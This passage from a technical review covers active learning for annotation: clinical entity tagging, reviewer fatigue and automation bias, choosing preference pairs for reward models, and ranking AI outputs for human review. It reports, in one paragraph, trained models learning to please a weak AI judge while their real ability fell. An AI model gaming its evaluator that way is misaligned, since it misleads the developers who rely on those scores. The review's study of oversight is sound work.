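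A likelier reason for relabelling's advantage is that it doesn't depend on knowing which worker is good at what. CEAL improved a great deal when it could use only the three most accurate workers, among whom a wrong choice does little harm. ActiveLab got slightly worse with the same three, because they charged more and the budget covered fewer texts.

Relabelling can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. All ten workers disagreed with the reference label on 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one. One of these articles reports a survey in which currency traders expected the dollar to fall. Nine workers labelled it "business" and one "sports", but the reference label is "world". There is a good case for "business", so some of these shared errors may be errors in the reference.

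Choosing the annotator along with the item is called proactive learning. Li, Nguyen and Ananiadou (2017), in *Proactive Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, applied it to entity marking with two annotators who differed in expertise and price. Cai, Zhou and Zheng (2020), in *Cost-Quality Adaptive Active Learning for Chinese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, score every pairing of a sentence with an annotator:

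Score = informativeness × expected quality / cost

The method scores a sentence's informativeness by averaging three uncertainty measures: least confidence, entropy and margin. It estimates an annotator's quality on that sentence from their accuracy on the 50 most similar labelled sentences, giving closer matches more weight. An annotator who is weak overall can therefore still be assigned the kinds of sentence they label well.

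When prices differ a lot, the formula can favour a cheap annotator who is often wrong, because it treats a wrong label as worthless when it may do harm. Suppose a sentence has an informativeness of 0.6. A doctor who charges 4 and would label it correctly with probability 0.95 scores 0.14. A student who charges 1 scores 0.45 if they are right 75% of the time, and 0.18 even if they are right only 30% of the time.

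In the experiments, Cai and colleagues first set the costs of three annotators at 1, 2 and 3, but the method always chose the cheapest, so they changed the costs to 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The trained model then reached an average F-measure of 0.667 at a cost of 84, compared with 0.656 at a cost of 105 when the best annotator labelled everything. This cut the cost by a fifth, but the "annotators" were three neural networks. Human errors depend on things the simulation leaves out, such as how long someone has been working.

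### Long days and rare targets

Most measurements of tired experts come from radiology. *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski et al., 2010) tested how well 40 radiologists and trainees found fractures before and after a day's work. Their AUC for telling images with fractures from healthy ones fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

It is less clear that accuracy falls within a single session. In English breast screening, two people read each mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial covering about 1.2 million women, in which half of the second readers went through their batch in reverse order so that the two readers wouldn't be tired on the same cases. Readers found cancer at nearly the same rate either way, in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, and their detection rate didn't fall as a batch went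 on.

So the case for limiting the length of the working day is stronger than the case for frequent breaks, though breaks take little time. The nurses in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* had 15-minute breaks, but the researchers didn't compare this schedule with any other.

Rare targets cause a larger drop in detection. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

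People who seldom see a target become quicker to decide that nothing is there, and this affects experts too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and also showed them in a session where half the cases had cancer. Experienced readers missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary screening and 12% in the session.

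This matters for anyone who reads AI transcripts, although the effect could be much larger or smaller for text. Reviewers probably stay alert when a monitor has filled their queue with likely problems, but they may miss a larger share of the problems in a random audit, where problems are rare. If ten of 1,000 audited transcripts are bad and the reviewer misses 30% of those, the audit finds seven.

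### When the machine answers first

Annotators who correct a model's tags may accept too many of them. Clancy and colleagues warned that pre-tagged text can bias inexperienced annotators towards the tagger's output. The measured results for entity marking, though, are fairly reassuring.

Lingren and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, used dictionaries to mark diagnoses, signs and symptoms in clinical trial announcements before annotators saw them. The annotators needed about 14% to 22% less time per entity, with no significant change in their accuracy or agreement. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, pre-annotation sped up the marking of identifying details in pathology reports and made little difference to quality, though the corpus's developers caution that a poor tool could reduce quality.

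By contrast, *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* reports that annotators reached an F-measure of 0.896 with pre-annotation and 0.820 without it, but saved no significant amount of time. The labels with and without pre-annotation were made in different annotation programs, so the interface may account for some of the gain.

Annotators do reject some of the software's suggestions. For *MedLexSp*, a Spanish medical dictionary, software marked 56,343 entities in 1,200 texts, and annotators then cut the total by 17%. Many of the errors they deleted were easy to spot, such as a separate mark on "pain" inside "headache" (in Spanish, *dolor de cabeza*). The figure doesn't show how many wrong marks they left in or how many unmarked entities they overlooked. A missing mark is probably harder to notice than a wrong one, because there is nothing on the screen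 to correct.

Active learning makes any such bias more harmful. Suppose a model's tags are wrong in five of 100 random sentences but in 30 of the 100 where its confidence is lowest, and an annotator checking the tags misses 40% of the wrong ones. The random batch ends up with two bad labels and the selected batch with 12.

People seem much more vulnerable to wrong suggestions when the answer is a judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

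| Readers' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions were far more common than a hospital would tolerate, which might have made readers more suspicious than they would be in practice. If so, the result is more worrying.

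Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose advice was free of errors scored 84.9% for their reasoning. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, and the gap after adjustment was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points per case on average.

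No group in this trial worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals suggests that it is. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below the level they reached unaided, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is a concern when they have to check long agent transcripts.

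Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors using it evidently ignored a lot of good advice.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale. The comparison pooled all the notes, so it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

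Warnings work only if they are specific and accurate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights help only if the other models detect the error. If all three wrongly interpret "MS" as morphine, a green light would make the doctor more likely to accept the error.

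Showing people a model's uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Highlighting individual words where the model's uncertainty was high made people agree with the AI more. Marking the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Neither display reliably improved their accuracy. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked parts had been verified.

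### Experts who disagree about AI work

Judgements of AI output often lack the reference answers that mammograms and written cases have, so it can be difficult even to say who made the error. For *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

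The researchers' first judgements agreed barely more often than coin flips would. When one of them preferred proposal A to proposal B, another had the same preference 53% of the time. Discussion had a mixed effect:

| | All judgements | Judgements made with strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Baig and colleagues say that discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Most of the increase seems to come from the filter, since discussion alone left overall agreement slightly lower. The strong-confidence group after discussion has only 65 comparisons, about half of them from one researcher, so the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance.

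The benchmark's estimated human agreement is higher still, at 77%, because its 92 pairs are clear cases. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Uncertainty sampling would instead select pairs that are hard to separate, and the labels on those may be little better than noise.

Some of the disagreement could come from haste. The schedule in *TASTE* gave the researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of the LessWrong post on the paper objected that this was too short. A language model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. It attributed 17% to somebody misreading the proposal, 9% to somebody not knowing of relevant earlier work, and 6% to confusing text. More time or a second reader could fix many of these.

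But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal good. A second reader doesn't settle these differences. Averaging the confident researchers' scores with their partners' original scores didn't raise agreement, which went from 59% to 57%. A team that wants consistent labels on such questions has to decide what it is looking for and write that into the instructions, or record the disagreement as part of the result.

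### Organising the reviewers' work

**Hidden check items** have known answers, and reviewers can't tell them apart from the rest. They show how often each reviewer is wrong. Including check items with planted problems also makes problems less rare, which should reduce misses. Precise estimates require many check items. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted problems has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

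Good check items are easy to make for drug names but hard for agent transcripts. An obvious planted failure tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention, and experts may not agree on the right answer for a subtle one.

Blind first readings protect against automation bias, because the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's. They also lose the time that pre-annotation saves, so it makes sense to use them on a random sample. If reviewers approve 95% of outputs when they can see a monitor's verdict and 85% of similar outputs when they can't, the verdict is probably swaying them.

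Annotators who can't see each other's work can still make the same mistake. In the project described in *Overview of the gene regulation network and the bacteria biotope tasks*, software marked entities before annotators worked through the texts double-blind and then resolved their conflicts. If the annotators saw the same markings, they could all accept the same error, and comparing their work would not reveal it.

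**Second readers** are most useful on hard items, where one person's error rate is high, and when the two readers are likely to make different mistakes. For "MS stable", a surgical nurse and a neurology nurse make a better pair than two surgical nurses. The second reader should not see the first reader's answer or the model's.

**Mixing easy and hard items** doesn't by itself make anyone more accurate. At the error rates in the nurse example, a batch of 50 hard and 50 random sentences would contain about 17 errors, compared with nine in an all-random batch and 25 in an all-hard one. The random half does give the team a fair sample for comparison. But mixing can make reviewers worse at catching harmful outputs, because when half the queue is harmless transcripts, they see fewer real problems and may start to miss them.

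## Does active selection improve the reward models trained on human judgements?

Developers train reward models on human judgements, much as the CAUSE developers trained their model on the nurses' labels. If query strategies carry over from clinical notes to frontier models at all, they should do so in reward modelling, but recent experiments have given conflicting results.

### From comparisons to a reward model

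People find it hard to score answers out of ten consistently. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a clinician often finds it simpler to say which of two diagnoses is more accurate than to score one. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairwise preferences, where a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the person preferred the second answer.

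The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred). Developers usually start from a language model and replace its final layer with a reward head, a small component that outputs one number.

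The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-N selection, in which another model writes, say, eight answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the other model, which writes several answers to each prompt and is trained to make the better-scoring ones more probable. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −3, and each is compared with the average of the other three, the first is 2.67 above and the last is 4 below, so training makes the first more probable and the last less probable.

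Too much of this training leads the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore maximise

Average reward − τ × (divergence from the original model)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure and τ sets the size of the penalty.

Much of the evidence on active selection comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This evidence is therefore more about which comparisons to choose than about reward models.

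### Choosing which answers to compare

In entity recognition, a query strategy ranks sentences. Here it ranks pairs of answers. Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted gap is closest to zero. Query-by-committee needs several reward models, and a cheap way to get them is to train several reward heads on one shared language model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, takes the average of the heads' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The same idea works on gaps, as in these three invented pairs:

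| Pair | Gaps predicted by three heads | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Disputed | 2, 0, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear contrast | 3.2, 3, 2.8 | 3 | 0.2 |

Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the toss-up from the disputed pair, because both have an average gap of zero. A committee selects the disputed pair, where a label would show at least one head to be wrong. All three heads predict that people would split evenly on the toss-up, so another label there would add little information.

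Reward heads can give an answer very different scores even when they agree on how much better it is than another answer, a problem that committees of taggers don't have. Suppose one head scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. The gap is the same for both heads, but the standard deviation of each answer's score is 2.8. Training on comparisons doesn't correct this, since adding a constant to all of a head's scores leaves every probability unchanged. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises scores whose sum is far from zero, and describes this step as often overlooked.

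*RewardUQ* found that no method of measuring uncertainty was consistently best. The language model's size and initialization mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that add heads to a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. A poor result for active selection may therefore come from poor uncertainty estimates.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used active selection early in this field, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games and asked which behaviour was better. They chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random choice.

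### The 2026 experiments

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) report gains from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports gains with simulated labels but none with human ones.

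| Study | Model trained | Source of labels | Budget | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B, by DPO and as a reward model | A large language model | Up to 60,000 comparisons in the main test | With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 |
| Zhao and Jun | A reward head on a fixed Gemma 2 2B | Stored human choices | Batches of 50 | More accurate on new pairs |
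| Oh and colleagues | Four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, by DPO | Reward models and the GPT-5 family | 10,000 examples per setting | No consistent gain, at about 20 times the running time per round |
| Zhou and Biyik | Small networks for simulated control tasks | Simulated choices, then crowd workers' | 60 comparisons | Three of five methods gained with simulated labels, and none with human labels |

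Even the two favourable results don't support a common rule, because their selection methods favour nearly opposite kinds of pair.

### Close calls or clear contrasts?

Zhao and Jun select close calls, and Melikidze and colleagues select clear contrasts. Both add credit for uncertainty:

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule = uncertainty about the gap − size of the predicted gap

DeltaUCB, from *ActiveUltraFeedback* = predicted gap + uncertainty about the two scores

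If we use the standard deviation in the invented example as the uncertainty, the greedy rule ranks the disputed pair first (2), followed by the toss-up (0.1) and the clear contrast (−2.8). DeltaUCB ranks the clear contrast first (3.2), followed by the disputed pair (2) and the toss-up (0.1).

The argument for labelling close calls is that a label is wasted if it can't change which answer the model prefers. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of comparison, and the true gap between the answers is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the other. A rule that selects only by uncertainty spreads its labels almost evenly. Zhao and Jun prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, it needs 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels to get every winner right. Their rule stops selecting the easy kinds once they are settled, which reduces the number to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, up to the same factors.

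On Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, reward heads trained with their rule predicted people's choices more accurately, averaged over 50 runs, than heads trained with random selection or four other strategies. The heads were also used to pick the best of eight answers. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, on average favoured the answers picked using their rule over those picked using every alternative, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

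Melikidze and colleagues had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing which two answers to label. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four general benchmarks and scored 0.290 on a test of reward models.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
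| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both look best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best against worst, after judging all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always a large Qwen 3 model against a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than choosing at random. For the reward model, it did slightly better than random, but the difference of 0.019 is just within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to chance. The gains come from pairing contrasting answers. The rule with the best DPO result required no judgements, because it assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model gives a better answer than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. However, that rule produced by far the worst reward model, perhaps because a reward model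 can fit those comparisons by learning to recognise the larger model's style.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different choices. Anthropic's dataset has two stored answers per prompt, so Zhao and Jun could choose only which prompts to label. Melikidze and colleagues labelled one pair of answers for every prompt and chose which two answers to pair. A developer could use one rule to choose prompts and the other to choose answers, though neither paper tested the combination.

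The aims also differ. Zhao and Jun's theory treats picking the wrong winner as equally bad whether the answers are nearly equal or far apart in quality. In best-of-N selection, confusing two nearly equal answers does little harm, but missing a terrible one could do a lot.

A simple calculation shows why extreme pairs of either kind can be uninformative. Suppose the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 1, so the gap equals the difference in that feature. The statistical information that one label gives about the weight is

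Information = (difference in the feature)² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. A gap of 0.1 gives 0.0025, a gap of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a gap of 6 gives 0.09. The most useful comparison is therefore between clearly different answers whose winner isn't quite a foregone conclusion.

With several features, a comparison between two answers with similar scores can also be informative. A choice between an accurate but rude answer and a polite but vague one shows how much people value accuracy relative to politeness, while a choice between two near copies shows almost nothing. Selecting only for small gaps in score doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why Zhao and Jun's rule also includes the uncertainty.

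### Where the answers come from

Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in reward doesn't guarantee a gain. Oh and colleagues also chose such pairs, after first picking the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, but their rule had no consistent advantage over random choice.

They offer two explanations. First, modern language models have learned so much in pretraining that they need only a small adjustment in behaviour, which almost any reasonable set of comparisons can provide. Second, the training was "online", meaning that the model being trained wrote all the candidate answers. Even a random pair therefore reflects the model's current behaviour and provides relevant training data.

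Strong pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since Melikidze and colleagues also started from a capable language model and found large gains. The pool of answers is a more likely explanation. Their answers came from 30 models of widely varying sizes, drawn from 12 families, so there were plenty of contrasting answers to select. Answers from a single model probably vary less in quality, so the choice of which ones to label matters less. Neither paper varied only the pool, so this remains a guess.

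Generating the wide pool takes a lot of computing. Thirty answers for each of 60,000 prompts come to 1.8 million, most of which never enter a comparison. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves labels, not computing. That could be a good trade when a doctor or a security expert has to judge the answers, but a poor one when a cheap language model judges them.

Active selection did help Oh and colleagues in one setting. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using randomly chosen pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The random runs varied widely, which suggests that a few collapsed while others were fine. The differences were much smaller for two stronger base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, so active selection may mainly protect fragile models.

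### Simulated and human labels

The experiment with the clearest contrast between simulated and human labels used no language models. Zhou and Biyik trained small reward networks on tasks such as making a simulated robot run or twirl a pen. The simulated labels came from a program that chose between two stretches of behaviour according to their true rewards and got roughly 5% to 15% of its choices wrong. After 60 such comparisons, an ensemble that chose its own comparisons predicted preferences much better than one given random comparisons. Two other methods also gained significantly from active selection. Zhou and Biyik's own method predicted preferences well, but its gain from active selection could have been due to chance (p = 0.077).

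These gains depended on the selection rule. The main tests used expected information gain, which for a choice between two answers equals the committee divergence used for tagging. With simple disagreement or entropy instead, the two methods that predicted preferences best did no better with active selection than without it.

They then repeated the test with choices that crowd workers had made in an earlier project. Active selection improved none of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, while each reward model assumed a single set. Two workers could then give opposite answers to the same question without either being wrong, and a method that treated their disagreement as uncertainty that more answers would resolve would keep selecting such questions.

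But none of the methods predicted the crowd's choices well, with or without active selection. Sixty comparisons may have been too few to learn such varied preferences, which would make this a weak test of selection. Zhao and Jun also found gains on stored human choices, so selection can help with human labels.

No annotator in any of the four studies worked through an actively chosen queue. The studies all counted comparisons and none measured time, the same weakness that made the early clinical simulations misleading. Close calls probably take people longer than obvious ones, and people make more mistakes on them. If so, a rule that prefers clear contrasts should produce quicker and more reliable labels, an advantage these experiments didn't measure.

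### What counts as an improvement?

The choice of test can affect whether active selection appears to help. Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. With a weak judge, the trained models sometimes learned to please the judge, winning more than 90% of these comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten points. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection won more comparisons in the harmlessness tests but active selection preserved more of the models' general ability, so which strategy did better there depends on which result a developer cares about.

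The same doubt applies to part of the gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. With DPO, more than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark graded by a language model. But DRTS also raised the score on a mathematics test with checkable answers by 0.055, compared with 0.024 for random selection, so its lead didn't come only from matching a judge's preferences.

The benefit was smaller for the reward model itself. Random pairs gave 0.278, compared with 0.339 for the best rule. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set without active selection, which is about a third fewer pairs, compared with more than 80% fewer for DPO. They suggest that reward models benefit more from variety than from contrast, which would explain why random choice did so well. A reward model has to score whatever answers another model produces, so it needs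 examples from the whole range.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and send the comparisons it is unsure about to another judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before answering. They trained a small reward model on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer and to measure how far each new pair was from its training data. They sent pairs beyond a threshold distance to DeepSeek-R1.

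They deliberately ignored the other kind of uncertainty, which arises when people would disagree with each other. A stronger judge can help with an unfamiliar question, but it can't resolve a disagreement that comes down to taste.

| Benchmark | Small model alone | Uncertain pairs routed | Same number routed at random | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 42.5% routed | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
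| RM-Bench, 44.1% routed | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending fewer than half of the pairs to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, achieved 86% of the improvement from sending them all. It took 609 seconds instead of 1,113, although uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones. RewardBench's safety questions were an exception, with random routing reaching 91.6% and uncertainty routing 90.0%. On RM-Bench's safety questions, uncertainty routing did better than random routing (92.7% against 91.6%).

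Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model. With about 18% of comparisons routed, the model won 29.8% of its contests on one benchmark, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing. The differences are small, and on another benchmark random routing sometimes did as well or better.

Uncertainty sampling clearly works better here than in most of the preference experiments, probably because the label only has to replace the small model's verdict on that pair, without also teaching the model something about other pairs. Finding a likely error is therefore enough. Xu and colleagues suggest feeding the judge's verdicts back into training, which would complete an active-learning loop, but they didn't test this.

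The judge can't correct the small model's confident mistakes, because only uncertain pairs reach it. The note in which a model confidently misreads "MS" as morphine poses the same problem. Even when a pair does reach the judge, both models may be wrong for the same reason.

RM-Bench gives some evidence of such a shared weakness. It pairs good and bad answers in different styles, and its hard comparisons pair a plainly written good answer with a more elaborate bad one. The small model was right on 87.2% of the easy comparisons and 44.9% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 78.9%. Elaborate style affects DeepSeek-R1 much less than the small model, but it still appears to bias its judgements. If a developer used those judgements as training labels, some of that bias would pass into the next reward model.

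Agreement between a reward model and an AI judge is weak evidence that both are right, because they can make the same errors. A queue of uncertain or disputed pairs would leave out these shared errors, so people would have to judge a sample of the pairs on which the two agree.

### Can a later model use the same labels?

AI developers replace their models often, so labels are more useful if the next model can learn from them too. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) had one model choose training examples for text classification and entity recognition, then trained a different model on them. The second model didn't consistently do better than it would have with randomly chosen examples. Any strategy based on uncertainty carries this risk, because the labels fill gaps in one model's knowledge and the next model may have different gaps.

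*ActiveUltraFeedback* offers a partial and more encouraging test. Melikidze and colleagues used an ensemble of reward heads to choose the comparisons, then trained separate models on them, including a new reward model. They also replaced DPO with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB were among the best selection rules with all three methods. The fixed pairing of a large and a small Qwen model had done best with DPO but did much worse with IPO and SimPO.

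The labels can remain useful when the training method changes, but all the trained models started from the same version of Tulu 3 8B, so the results don't show whether the labels would help a stronger model with a different starting point. A stronger model might already avoid every mistake in the weaker answers, so comparing those answers would teach it little.

Online training is likely to make labels even harder to reuse, because it compares answers written by the current model, and a later model may seldom write similar ones. A label on a clear difference in quality, such as a correct diagnosis against a wrong one, should stay useful longer than a label chosen because one particular reward model's prediction was uncertain.

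With modest extra effort, a developer can check whether selected labels still help a new model by labelling some random pairs as well. The team trains one copy of the new model on selected pairs and another on the same number of random pairs, then compares them on human choices that neither copy was trained on. If the selected labels no longer help, the team can still use the random ones.

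## Which AI outputs should a person check first?

When people check outputs to prevent harm, and not to train a reward model, their time should go where it prevents the most damage. An output's review value is the harm that a reviewer can expect to prevent per minute of checking it:

Review value = probability of error × harm × chance that the reviewer corrects the error / minutes

Suppose three outputs are waiting for review. X is a chatbot's reply to a customer, Y is a coding agent's change to a payment system, and Z is an invoice whose total looks wrong. The units of harm are arbitrary.

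| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Harm if wrong | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of correction | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Minutes to review | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Entropy (bits) | **1.00** | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | **5.0** | 1.9 |
| Review value | 0.090 | 0.025 | **0.342** |

Ranking by entropy selects X, ranking by expected harm selects Y, and ranking by review value selects Z. Entropy gives Y and Z the same score because it scores an output that is almost certainly wrong the same as one that is almost certainly right. This can be reasonable in training, where a label that confirms the model's confident prediction changes the model little, but not for catching errors, where a likely and easily fixed mistake is the best use of five minutes.

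Y comes last because this reviewer would probably miss the fault, even after 40 minutes. The payment change still needs some check, perhaps by a different reviewer or through a safeguard such as a trial run on a copy of the system.

Suppose a payments engineer would find the fault in Y with probability 0.8, also in 40 minutes. Checking Y would then prevent 4 units of harm, or 0.1 units per minute, and Z would still rank first. But an engineer with exactly 40 minutes who starts with Z won't have time for Y. Checking Z and X would prevent only 2.16 units in total, so checking Y alone would be better. Ranking by value per minute works well when every item takes little of the available time to check, but less well when a few take much longer.

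The chance of correction is usually the hardest factor to estimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends hidden check items and suggests using real past cases as well. A team first judges each case without time pressure, then compares its verdict with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

The probability of a rare disaster is also hard to estimate. If the chance of an error in Y is 0.5% rather than the estimated 5%, its estimated review value is ten times too high, and few teams have enough data to tell the difference. A fixed rule avoids this problem. *Risks and Controls* would send a person every action that is high-impact, irreversible, novel, external or low-confidence, whatever its estimated review value.

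### A benchmark with planted errors

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a formula with the same four factors on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. They built the answers themselves and planted an error in half of them. They gave every answer the same review cost, so only the other three factors affected the ranking.

When a reviewer had time to check 144 answers, ranking by the risk of error alone and ranking by review value did equally well at finding wrong answers. Both left about 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But a fixed rule could repair about 43 of the errors in the risk-ranked queue, for example by copying the right number from the table, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue.

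That gain came at a price. Here is what the review-value queue missed in one run:

| Planted error | Severity | Correctability | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 2 | 0.42 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 3 | 0.20 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 2 | 0.09 | 100% |

The queue caught nearly all the changed numbers, which were the easiest errors to fix and among the least serious. It missed every overstated claim and most of the wrong conclusions. When Park and colleagues weighted the errors by severity, risk ranking left 54.9% of the weighted total unreviewed, and review value left 66.8%.

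Park and colleagues set both scales by hand. Correctability varied by a factor of 11 and severity by only a factor of three, so correctability had more influence on the ranking. The harm that an agent can do varies far more than that, from a clumsy sentence to a deleted database, and a realistic severity scale would move severe errors up the queue.

The benchmark also counts an error as corrected only when a fixed rule can repair the answer, and it has no such rule for wrong conclusions or overstated scope. A human reviewer who can't repair an overstated claim can still withhold it. When the aim is to prevent harm, the chance of correction should include blocking, pausing and reversing, which would raise the value of checking the errors that this queue ignored.

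Review value's advantage over risk ranking also depends on the hand-set numbers. When Park and colleagues raised the correctability estimates by 0.2, the review-value queue did slightly worse than risk ranking, even on their own measure of repair.

### When can a second opinion change the decision?

A reviewer may know a great deal that the model doesn't and still make no difference, because the right action is the same whatever the reviewer says. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call the missing quantity boundary regret. It is what a team would lose by sticking to the model's choice after hearing the second opinion:

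Boundary regret = expected reward of the best action now − expected reward of the model's original action now

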